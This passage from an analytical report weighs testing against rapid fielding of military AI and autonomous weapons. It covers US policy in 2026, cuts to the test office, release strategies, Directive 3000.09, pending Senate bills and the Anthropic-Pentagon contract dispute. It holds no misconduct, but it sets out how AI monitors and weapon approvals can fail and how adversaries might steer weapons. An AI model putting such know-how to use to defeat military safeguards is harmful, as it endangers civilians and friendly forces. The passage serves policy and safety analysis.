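Fielding first can be the right choice when a failure would do little harm and users would notice it. It is much harder to defend for a tool that recommends strikes, because users may discover its worst mistakes only after people have died, if at all. For cases in between, armed forces can run a tool on live data without acting on its output, or give it to a few units first. Both approaches need testers after release, but the United States has pushed for faster fielding while cutting the office that oversees operational tests.

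### The case for speed

Test reports leave out the harm caused by delay. If the launcher detector would save two soldiers a month, a six-month trial means twelve deaths that the detector would have prevented, and no investigator will trace them to the trial. An analyst who watches drone video for 16 hours a day will also miss things, so holding a tool back until it is nearly perfect can mean relying on something worse.

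The Pentagon also has a long record of slow delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average expected time to a first capability at about 12 years for 79 major weapon programmes, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Such programmes are a poor guide to software timelines, but they help explain the impatience to field systems sooner.

Early users can show developers what to fix. GAO found that leading companies aim for a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough capability for customers to value, and then improve it through repeated testing and feedback. Project Maven's engineers worked similarly when they sat beside analysts.

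Models also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable doubled its score on one set of vision questions between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If a company replaces its model every two months, the tested version will be three releases behind by the end of a six-month test, and soldiers may be issued a worse tool than the one they use at home.

These are good reasons to hurry, but they don't show that testing causes most of the delay. Programme managers often blame delays on problems found in tests. GAO compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it reveals faults that were already there. The original plans had assumed that the tests would go well. Skipping the tests would have saved time, but the systems would still have had the faults.

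Users also find only the faults they can see. A logistics officer will notice when an app loses track of a ship, but an analyst who opens only flagged images will not see a launcher that the software missed. The public learned of the outdated records behind the Minab school strike only after the missile hit, and a fault in a targeting tool could go unnoticed for just as long.

### What a month of testing is worth

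A simple comparison shows when waiting pays. Let b be the monthly benefit of having the system, m the number of months of extra testing, and L the loss if the system fails badly. Testing lowers the probability of such a failure from p₀ to p₁. Waiting pays if:

m × b < (p₀ − p₁) × L

If a system provides 1 unit of benefit a month once fielded, delaying it for six months of testing forgoes 6 units. If testing lowers the probability of failure from 20 to 5 per cent and a failure would lose 100 units, it reduces the expected loss by 15 units, so testing first is better. If a failure would lose only 30 units, the reduction is 4.5 units and the system should be fielded now. The two options are equal when a failure would lose 40 units.

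A programme can also test for less than six months. If each month of testing removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the probability falls from 20 to about 5 per cent in six months. The monthly reduction shrinks from 4 percentage points in the first month to about 1 in the seventh. Testing is worthwhile for seven months if the loss is 100 and for one month if it is 30, so even a fairly harmless tool should get a short test.

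War can make it better to field a system without testing it first. If fighting raises the monthly benefit from 1 to 5 units and the loss stays at 100, even the first month of testing gives up 5 units of benefit to prevent 4 units of loss. But war may also raise the loss, because forces use the tool more often and for more serious decisions.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and the people who estimate them have a stake in the result. An office that wants to field its product may put the initial risk at 8 per cent instead of 20. The benefit and the loss can also fall on different people. A commander gains time, while civilians near the target bear much of the risk, and the calculation is right only if officials count both the benefit and the loss.

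### The January 2026 strategy

In the AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's digital and AI office to work with vendors so that forces can have the latest models within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat meeting that deadline as a primary criterion. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, and the Department of War lists testing and certification among its "blockers". In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

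The board cannot waive the legal requirement that the Pentagon's operational test office approve the operational test plans of major acquisition programmes. But a tool like the launcher detector may never become a major programme, and the board could presumably waive the manual on operational testing of AI, because it is department policy, not law.

Hegseth justified the approach by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" usually means how well a system does what its developers and users intend, but the strategy does not define the word. In terms of the formula, Hegseth is claiming that, for military AI in general, delay does more harm than testing would prevent. That is plausible for a tool that searches policy documents, but the claim needs evidence for a tool that ranks targets, and the strategy does not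 estimate either amount of harm.

Some testing can fit within the thirty-day target. The companies test their models before release, and a unit with thousands of stored, labelled examples could test a new model on them in an afternoon. A realistic trial with tired operators is much harder to fit in. The target is therefore reasonable for programmes that prepared their test sets in advance, but risky for others.

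So far the Pentagon has struggled to move that fast even with office software. Hegseth announced in January that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the department's GenAI.mil portal later that month. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), it arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT. Testing may or may not have caused the seven-month delay.

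The army is trying to shorten a different step, the security accreditation of vendors' software. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on 23 October, and Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that leading AI models will soon help with the security tests. Faster accreditation could save significant time without weakening any check on performance, though an accredited detector can still miss launchers.

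Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to clear away many of its old barriers, but they object that it has not built the capacity to evaluate the systems that now get through. They argue that a rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because if nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators will discover them, stop trusting the model and work around it. To support their concern about reliability, they cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument about trust does not depend on the figures.

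### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for access to the most advanced models "without delay". It also calls for "rigorous" testing, and sets deadlines for work on both deployment and testing.

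| Task | Who leads it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September 2026 |
| Roadmap for computing, including an AI test range if money is available | White House science adviser and budget office | 3 September 2026 |
| Faster purchasing of advanced models from several vendors | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | 3 October 2026 |
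| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Pentagon, intelligence director and National Security Agency (NSA) | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Pentagon, through the NSA, and intelligence director | 3 October 2026 |

The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The agencies do not appear to have published the test methods or the assurance strategy by early December. This is weak evidence that they missed the deadline, because White House officials review both documents before publication and parts of the methods may be classified. There are signs of activity. The NSA has taken a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing companies' models, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,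 top official says*). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) advises contractors that the memorandum's principles, including assurance, will probably become contract terms.

Readers disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, dismisses the commitments to constitutional rights as lip service. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, are more positive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. In his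 reading, agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policy, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

The text supports Nguyen's account of what agencies are supposed to build. Its definition of robustness is demanding, since a system must maintain its performance even outside its intended operating conditions. But the new purchasing rules and the test methods are due on the same day, and nothing in the published text requires agencies to hold off buying until the methods are ready.

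Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't fund assurance or name an office responsible for it. They are largely right, although the memorandum does name the officials who must write the test methods. It doesn't specify who decides whether a particular system has passed. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and isn't in the memorandum's published text.

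### Cuts to the test office

If more testing happens after fielding, someone has to examine the results. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from members of Congress who oppose recent cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The services run the tests, and the office reviews their plans and writes a separate assessment of the results.

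On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he cited an internal review that found redundant functions and said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. A year later the Pentagon had still given no analysis to justify the cuts, according to Senator Warren's office.

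The size of the cut depends on what one counts. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives the earlier workforce as 94 people, while the letter, citing GAO, gives 126 authorised civilian posts. The number of programmes the office oversees fell at the same time from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per staff member therefore rose from just under three to just under four by Defense One's figures, and the number per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six.

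GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a second audit with the same main title, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some of their programmes. Staff also had no access for about two months to the central store of test data, which was managed by a contractor. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Fast-track programmes are the least covered. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's route for rapid prototyping and fielding.

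A former senior official told Defense One in 2025 that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services still had strong test organisations. The official said a change in testing standards would be more worrying. Six months later, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, and in January he gave the Barrier Removal Board the power to grant waivers. The official's reassurance was reasonable at the time, but it depended on testing standards staying in place, which is now doubtful.

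Outsiders have also lost access to the results. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office missed a deadline from Congress to report how the cuts had affected its work, and by the end of July its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the separate office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. Neither account links a faulty AI tool to the cuts, but with fewer people looking, a lack of reported faults is less reassuring than it was.

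Other militaries face the same choice. In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, which makes named officials responsible for AI risks throughout a system's life. Despite its elaborate principles for responsible AI, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, only six months after stating its requirement. Chinese defence researchers have raised concerns in their own journals about poor data and inadequate testing, according to a 2024 CSET study. The Chinese military publishes too little about its tests for anyone to say whether it fields such systems faster.

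### Testing after release

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a tool receives live data and records its answers, but nobody acts on them, so its mistakes harm nobody. The staff work as before, and testers compare the results later. The launcher detector would be tested on the real mix of terrain, weather and camouflage, and testers would also discover routine faults, such as a data feed that drops out every night.

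The comparison reveals only the cases where the tool and the staff disagree. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 launchers. If analysts independently miss 5 per cent, they will find about 47 or 48 of those 50, so testers will learn about nearly all the detector's misses. But if netting hides 30 of the 50 from analysts too, testers will learn about at most 20. Nobody sees the tool's recommendations during silent running, so it also gives no evidence about automation bias or how the enemy would react to actions based on those recommendations. It suits detectors better than planning tools, because nobody would carry out the plans.

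In a staged release, one unit gets the tool first, then several, then everyone. Testers can watch real operators under real workloads while a common fault can affect only a few of them. They can still miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses and the first unit uses the tool 500 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 39 per cent. When 100 units each use the tool 500 times, the army should expect about 50 cases. Testers can reduce the risk by choosing first units that work in different places, including some that did not volunteer, and by deciding beforehand what result would stop the expansion.

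Limits on the operating envelope keep a tool out of conditions where testers know it does badly. The detector in the earlier example missed 2 per cent of launchers on open ground and 30 per cent in woodland. A commander could restrict it to open ground, but only 30 per cent of the launchers in the field were there, so analysts would have to find the rest by hand. A rule against using the detector on netted launchers would not work, because an operator who knew that a launcher was under netting would not need the detector. Limits work best when software can enforce them using something it can measure, such as location, sensor type or time of day.

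For conditions that nobody listed, developers can add a monitor that compares each new input with the training data. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers before producing its answer. If a new image's list is far from those of all the training images, the monitor warns the operator or sends the image to an analyst.

Such warnings can take up a lot of analysts' time. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 daily images are unfamiliar, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Analysts then get 585 warnings a day, of which only 90 are correct, and ten unfamiliar images still get through. Raising the threshold would reduce the false warnings but let more unfamiliar images through. The monitor also misses changes in what familiar data means, as when a new address becomes a sign that someone has fled their home. It may also miss a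 good decoy, which can look familiar.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, limits how long a fault lasts, but it cannot find the fault or undo a strike. Suppose an update makes an extra 2 per cent of 1,000 daily recommendations wrong, adding 20 errors a day. A unit that takes ten days to notice and one day to switch back will have received 220. Halving the time to notice would prevent 100 of these errors, compared with 10 for halving the time to switch, so regular checks on a sample of recommendations matter more than a quick switch. The unit also needs a working copy of the old version. That is difficult if a vendor hosts the model and retires old releases, though it should become easier if agencies enforce Memorandum 11's rule that no company may materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

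Finally, an approval can be set to lapse, for example after six months or as soon as the model, the sensor or the region changes. The tool would then go back to a narrower use until someone repeated the tests. Retesting can catch a slow decline in performance that nobody was looking for. It does not help if the enemy changes its camouflage netting the day after a test, and busy officers may renew approvals as a formality. It also fits badly with a 30-day target for new models, because testers may have to repeat their work every month if approval lapses with each new version.

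### Choosing how to release a system

The table extends the earlier formula to compare these methods, again using invented figures. It shows the benefit over six months minus the expected losses. At the start, there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has an undiscovered fault. Six months on a test range lowers that chance to 5 per cent. Six months of silent running lowers it to 3 per cent, because the data are real, and a six-month release to a tenth of the units lowers it to 2 per cent, because the users are real as well. During that limited release, the army gets a tenth of the benefit and a fault does a tenth of the damage.

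| First six months | Loss of 30 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full release at once | **0** | −4 | −14 |
| Range tests, then full release | −1.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Silent running, then full release | −0.9 | −1.5 | **−3** |
| Release to a tenth of units, then full release | −0.6 | **−1.4** | −3.4 |

On these figures, immediate full release is best for losses below about 34, limited release is best between 34 and 60, and silent running is best above 60. Limited release does well only because testers learn more from it than from range tests. If it lowered the risk only to 5 per cent, as range tests do, it would be worse than range tests at a loss of 50 or 100.

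The assumption about damage is the most likely to fail. A tenth of the units will cause a tenth of the harm if the harm comes from many small errors, such as late deliveries. But a single unit could hit a school or start a border clash. If a fault in the limited release could cause the whole loss of 100, the result in that row would be −21.4, the worst in the table. Tools that could cause such harm should go through silent running before any live use.

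The lower probabilities for silent running and limited release also depend on someone comparing the records, following up the warnings and having the authority to stop the expansion. Without those people, limited release only slows full release, and silent running delays it without anyone learning from the results. If the loss is 50 or 100, a programme that cannot staff either option would do better to finish its range tests first.

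## What does this mean for autonomous weapons?

Armed forces can field an autonomous weapon fairly soon if it does one job, in a small area, for a short time, against something that looks like nothing else nearby. A weapon that searches a populated area and picks its own targets needs far stronger evidence that it works, because nobody checks each choice and it encounters many more things it must not attack. American policy roughly follows this distinction. The Pentagon was due to update that policy in September 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a new version, and in December Congress was still working out its own rules.

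### Counting what a weapon must not attack

An autonomous weapon has no reviewer to catch its mistakes before it strikes, so it acts on all of them. The resulting harm depends heavily on how many harmless objects the weapon encounters.

Suppose a weapon meets N objects that it must not attack, and wrongly attacks any one of them with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is:

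1 − (1 − f)^N

The table applies this formula to two uses of the same detector, with invented numbers. In the first, an operator picks out a vehicle and the drone only has to track it for the last few seconds of flight. In the second, the drone searches a town for launchers by itself.

| | Final guidance to a chosen vehicle | Search of a town |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other objects the weapon meets | 3 | 5,000 |
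| Chance of a wrong attack per mission, if f is 0.1% | 0.3% | 99% |
| Highest f that keeps this chance to 1% | 0.33% | 0.0002% |
| Trials without failure to show that f is this low (95% confidence) | About 900 | About 1.5 million |
| Time at 100 trials a day | 9 days | 41 years |

The same detector can therefore be good enough for final guidance but hopeless at open-ended search. Final guidance is also easier in ways the formula leaves out. The operator has already made the value judgement about whether the vehicle is worth attacking and has seen what surrounds it, and little will change in the next few seconds. A drone that searches for an hour may reach a street that filled with people after its launch.

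Missile defence is narrow because a ballistic missile's speed and path set it apart from almost everything else in the sky, and engineers can check the calculation on a test range. The missile may also land while the system waits for a person. The benefit of having such a system during an attack is very large in the formula for deciding how long to test.

But air defences also have to recognise friendly aircraft, which are much more common than enemy missiles. Suppose allied aircraft fly 40,000 sorties in a war and each comes within range of five batteries. That gives 200,000 chances for a mistake. If a battery wrongly fires once in 100,000 chances, the army should expect to shoot at two friendly aircraft, and has an 86 per cent chance of shooting at one or more. Testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the error rate is even that low. A commander can reduce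 the danger much sooner by routing aircraft around the batteries, or by using a manual mode like the Patriot's when a missile attack is unlikely.

Autonomous weapons that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. If one human analyst misreads an image, another may read it correctly, but five hundred of these drones will all tend to misread it in the same way. An enemy who finds a weakness in one drone has therefore found a weakness that all of them share.

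### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on these weapons. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its attacks, but it does not require a person to approve each one. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense.

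The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular column of tanks, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous if it finds its own way there. A model of tank does not count as a group, so a missile sent to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres is autonomous. Final guidance to a chosen vehicle is semi-autonomous, and therefore less regulated.

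Both kinds need realistic testing, whichever purchasing route the programme takes. Testers have to consider an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. They must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. After later software changes, testers check that the safety features still work.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

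At the first review, the officials examine the design and the test plan. The weapon must be able to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The design and the plan for using the weapon must also account for the risk to anything that is not a target. At the second review, the officials check that the weapon's performance has been assessed under realistic conditions, that operators can understand its status and switch it off, and that there is a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the use that could cause failures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

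The directive's definition of fielding makes this harder to avoid because it covers any operational use, including that of a prototype. A service therefore cannot use an experimental weapon in war and classify that use as a trial. Tests and exercises do not count as fielding, and Horowitz said the directive does not cover science and technology work at all.

The directive contains no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, though an under secretary oversees the setting of them. It requires officials to have "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work, and to reduce the likelihood and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It sensibly ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of a mistake. A reviewer who followed that principle would ask for far more evidence about the drone searching a town than about the one following a chosen vehicle.

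### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

The last three may be used only against equipment and other objects, not people. These limits reduce both the number of things the weapon might wrongly attack and the harm from a mistake. A supervisor can also help, but faces the same problems with speed and automation bias as the reviewers. A supervisor watching 30 weapons that each begin an attack every ten minutes has 20 seconds for each attack.

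The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The testing requirements still apply, as they do to weapons that are exempt from the reviews. A programme with a waiver should therefore still test its weapon, but the three officials who would have asked for the results are no longer involved. The defence law for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on autonomous weapon waivers, which LawAI lists among the law's most notable AI measures.

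*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a GAO report of October 2026 in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and countering camouflage, two tasks at which detectors are known to do badly in new conditions. Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with the department's AI principles a condition for approval, so these lapses bear on whether a weapon can be approved.

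### When a changed weapon needs another review

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if it differs too much from the approved version for the original approval to cover it. The directive lists five kinds of difference.

| What differs | Why the earlier tests may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not predict |
| Missions | A weapon that defended a ship at sea meets different traffic when it hunts vehicles on land |
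| Operating environments | A detector tested in sand may do worse in snow or woodland |
| Targets | New vehicles look different, and the old ones may have become rare |
| Expected countermeasures | An enemy can put netting on every launcher |

The last four are forms of distribution shift, though the directive does not use the term. The rule is a sound response to the problem because it treats approval as permission for a particular use, not as a permanent property of the weapon.

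Even a detector that worked equally well everywhere could need a new review when the weapon is used somewhere new. Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks one in every 10,000 harmless vehicles it meets. The chance of at least one wrong attack per mission is 0.2 per cent in a desert where it meets 20 such vehicles, but 18 per cent in farmland where it meets 2,000.

The directive does not define a "substantial" difference, and a programme approved for "arid and temperate regions" could move its weapon much further than one approved for a single desert. The rule also refers to modified versions, so it might not cover an unchanged weapon that encounters new camouflage. A separate requirement that the services watch for environmental changes that call for more testing partly closes this gap, but it helps only if someone notices the new camouflage.

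An enemy can change its camouflage netting in an afternoon, faster than three senior officials can review a weapon. The practical protection is for commanders to suspend or restrict the weapon's use while testers find out how well it works against the new netting. The directive gives commanders a reason to do this because it requires them to use each weapon in keeping with its testing and approval.

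### The overdue update

Memorandum 11 required the defense secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending on 24 July, Just Security reported. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the published policy. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, but outsiders don't yet know what it would change.

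CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. This would address an inconsistency in the directive. A small armed drone may now need two senior reviews, while a program that supplies targets to an entire force needs none if a person approves its recommendations. But the three officials could not review every update to software that changes each month. They would have to approve a range of permitted changes and leave testers to check that each update stayed within it.

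Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision would weaken the existing safeguards. In a letter on 12 June, he asked Hegseth to answer six questions within two weeks (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support tools cause it, and how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm.

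Gallego's other two questions are about the danger that an enemy might deliberately try to make an American weapon hit the wrong thing, so that the host country closes its bases or airspace to US forces. Ordinary tests can easily miss this danger, since most tests with decoys measure how often a weapon wastes its explosive on a dummy. To answer his questions, testers would need a team that tries to steer the weapon towards a friendly or civilian vehicle, which could work even on a weapon that ignores every decoy tank.

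None of the six questions requires a measured error rate, so the Pentagon could answer them all fully without revealing how reliable any weapon is.

### The Senate's proposed rules

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology while specifying what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

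The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful part for testers, because near misses are much more common than mistaken attacks and so reveal problems sooner. The draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

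Much of the committee's text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law, with some important differences.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weapons | Weapons and other military AI |
| Who approves fielding | Three senior officials | One under secretary, in consultation with the vice chairman |
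| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use differs substantially | Three years, including for substantially similar variants |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised, used against objects, and defending bases or vehicles | Supervised and used against objects in sudden or massed attacks, with no limit on what they defend |
| Testing of exempt weapons | Required | Outside the bill's own testing duty |

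The expiry date is an improvement, because it forces someone to look again even when nobody has reported a change. But a weapon retrained every month would go through 36 versions in the three years before expiry, and officials could treat all of them as substantially similar. The exemptions would also be looser than they are now. A weapon outside the bill's testing duty would still have to meet the directive's testing requirements, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time.

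Unlike the directive, the bill would let the defense secretary exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. It makes sense to judge a weapon by its results instead of assuming that supervision makes it safer, but comparing systems this way takes many more trials than showing that one is adequate. The committees would also need the results at the start of the 30 days.

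On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, which combines its own version with the one the House passed in July. Negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions, so a rule in the June draft may not be in the final bill.

### A command before the weapons

The Pentagon is building an organisation to field autonomous systems faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the command's schedule: talks with Congress by 31 December, a proposed commander by 7 January 2027, and "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027.

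That last date is for opening a headquarters, not for fielding a weapon. The command could open on time with nothing more autonomous than drones that follow a planned route, or open late when individual units already use weapons that choose their own targets. A new combatant command needs legislation, and the Senate committee's bill would permit one for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the committee's summary. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

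The command's approved mission is to build uncrewed systems rapidly, cheaply and in large numbers. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing. A single headquarters could still help testers by collecting reports of failures from every service and keeping testers from duplicating trials. It would also be under pressure to show results within a year.

Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drive to field autonomous drones quickly, ran into similar pressure. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported immense technological and personnel challenges in buying and developing the systems. A service may receive drones that can fly without a pilot years before it has evidence that they can be trusted to pick targets, so anyone using such programmes to estimate when autonomous weapons will arrive needs to separate the two dates.

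### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the reliability of AI became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

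Tests could confirm or refute this claim, although the quoted statement gives no failure rate. The published evidence mostly supports it. Even the best general-purpose models still misread some simple images, and tend to repeat the same mistake on every try. But models have improved since Amodei spoke, so his judgement about "today" needs checking against each new generation. His claim also has little bearing on most existing weapons. A missile seeker runs a small program built for one task, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

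The argument for the government's position is that elected officials and commanders, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights within the law. A commander who depends on a model also needs to know that its maker will not withdraw or restrict it during an operation. The argument for Anthropic's position is that a model may perform badly at a use that is lawful in principle. Aircraft makers state the speeds and loads at which their products are safe, and nobody regards this as interference in military policy. But they do not usually forbid an air force to exceed those limits, whereas Anthropic wanted terms that would have forbidden the military to exceed the limits it set for its model.

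The dispute would matter less if both sides trusted the existing reviews. A weapon that relied on an unreliable model should fail the tests in Directive 3000.09 whatever the contract allowed. But the Pentagon is rewriting that directive, and the deputy secretary can waive its reviews.

The Pentagon responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the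 case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### A ban, a human role or case-by-case review

Some supporters of a ban argue that no affordable test will provide enough evidence if a weapon must almost never attack the wrong target and the enemy can choose the conditions. Others hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it proves in testing. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects cannot be adequately predicted, and for restricting the rest.

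A ban would be hard to verify because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on settings that no inspector could see from outside. A complete ban would also remove defences against attacks too fast for people to handle, which is why many proposals, including the Red Cross's, leave room for weapons used only against objects.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, parts of which went into the committee's draft, would require a human role. It is hard to decide what the person has to do. If a person must approve every attack, the weapon needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. A weapon that loses its link must either give up the attack, which makes jamming an effective defence, or carry on alone, which defeats the rule. A person can instead set the area, the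 time and the type of target before launch. Those limits still apply if the link is jammed, but they protect civilians only as long as the area stays as the person expected, so the time limit needs to be short.

Under case-by-case review, as in Directive 3000.09, officials can treat a missile interceptor differently from a drone that searches a town. Such review depends on officials having good evidence and the freedom to refuse. Both are in doubt when the results are secret, the test office has lost staff and the secretary has declared delay the greater risk. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to write safeguards into the defence bill, which would at least prevent the Pentagon from removing them by itself.

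How much these approaches differ in practice depends on the weapon. A reviewer who insisted on direct evidence for the drone that searches a town would have to wait for 41 years of trials, and until then the drone would be prohibited, as it would be under a ban. When a drone only guides itself on the final approach to a vehicle that an operator has chosen, a person has already made the decision, and about nine days of trials without a failure could support the claim that the drone will carry it out.

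## What does this mean for nuclear command systems?

How soon a force can responsibly field AI in nuclear command depends on the task. If software forecasts that a missile part will wear out, technicians can soon find out whether the forecast was right. Nobody has seen how attack-warning software performs in a real nuclear attack, and testing alone could not show that its warnings are reliable enough to base a launch on. AI advice on whether to launch is even harder to test, because nobody could establish afterwards what the right answer was. Most nuclear states have promised that humans will make that decision, so the more immediate danger is that AI shapes what leaders believe before they decide.

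### The five functions of nuclear command

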